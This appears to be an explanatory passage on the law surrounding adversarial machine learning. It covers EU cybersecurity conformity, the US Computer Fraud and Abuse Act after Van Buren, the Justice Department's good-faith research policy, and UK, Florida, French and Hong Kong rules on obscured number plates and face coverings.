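The European Union's amending regulation also repeats a shortcut for products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of connected products. A product that meets that law's relevant conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This avoids testing the same product twice, but how well it protects against adversarial examples will depend on whether the assessment includes tests for them.

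### Researchers and US computer-misuse law

In the United States, a researcher who attacks someone else's system may face prosecution or a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending information or code, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system or its data.

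The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to apply to adversarial examples. A researcher who sends an altered image to a public service uses it in the normal way, but may break its terms of use and make it give a wrong answer. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that the courts would read the Act narrowly, and argued that this would improve security in the long term.

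The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, not misusing access the user already has. This makes it harder to prosecute someone merely for sending a model unwelcome queries. But the court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits, and it did not decide when a misleading input counts as damage.

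In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that is meant to find or correct a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A researcher is therefore safer testing a purchased copy of the software on their own computer than probing a live service, although the software licence may restrict testing the copy too.

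### Number plates and covered faces

Laws on number plates are much clearer, and some protect machine reading explicitly. In the United Kingdom, regulation 11 of the Road Vehicles (Display of Registration Marks) Regulations 2001 forbids treating a plate in a way that makes it harder to read or impairs a true photograph of it. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes prohibits coatings and other materials that interfere with detecting or recording a plate's details. Florida changed this from a traffic infraction to a criminal offence in 2025. An adversarial pattern on a plate would probably break both laws even if people could still read the number.

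These provisions concern only the plate, so their wording does not prohibit a patterned wrap like the one in the noRecognition test if the plate stays clear. The covered windows in that test would raise a separate legal problem, because other rules require drivers to have a proper view of the road.

Laws on face coverings vary more. A French law of October 2010 prohibits wearing anything in public that is intended to conceal the face, with exceptions for purposes such as health, work and sport. Hong Kong's Prohibition on Face Covering Regulation, introduced during the 2019 protests, applies to certain public gatherings. It bans any covering likely to prevent identification, and its definition includes paint, so it could apply to make-up designed to defeat face detection. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000.

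Neither text deals with clothing that hides the wearer from a person detector but leaves the face bare. A patterned shirt of this kind would fall outside the ban at a Hong Kong protest, yet someone there could be prosecuted for wearing face paint even if software still recognised them.
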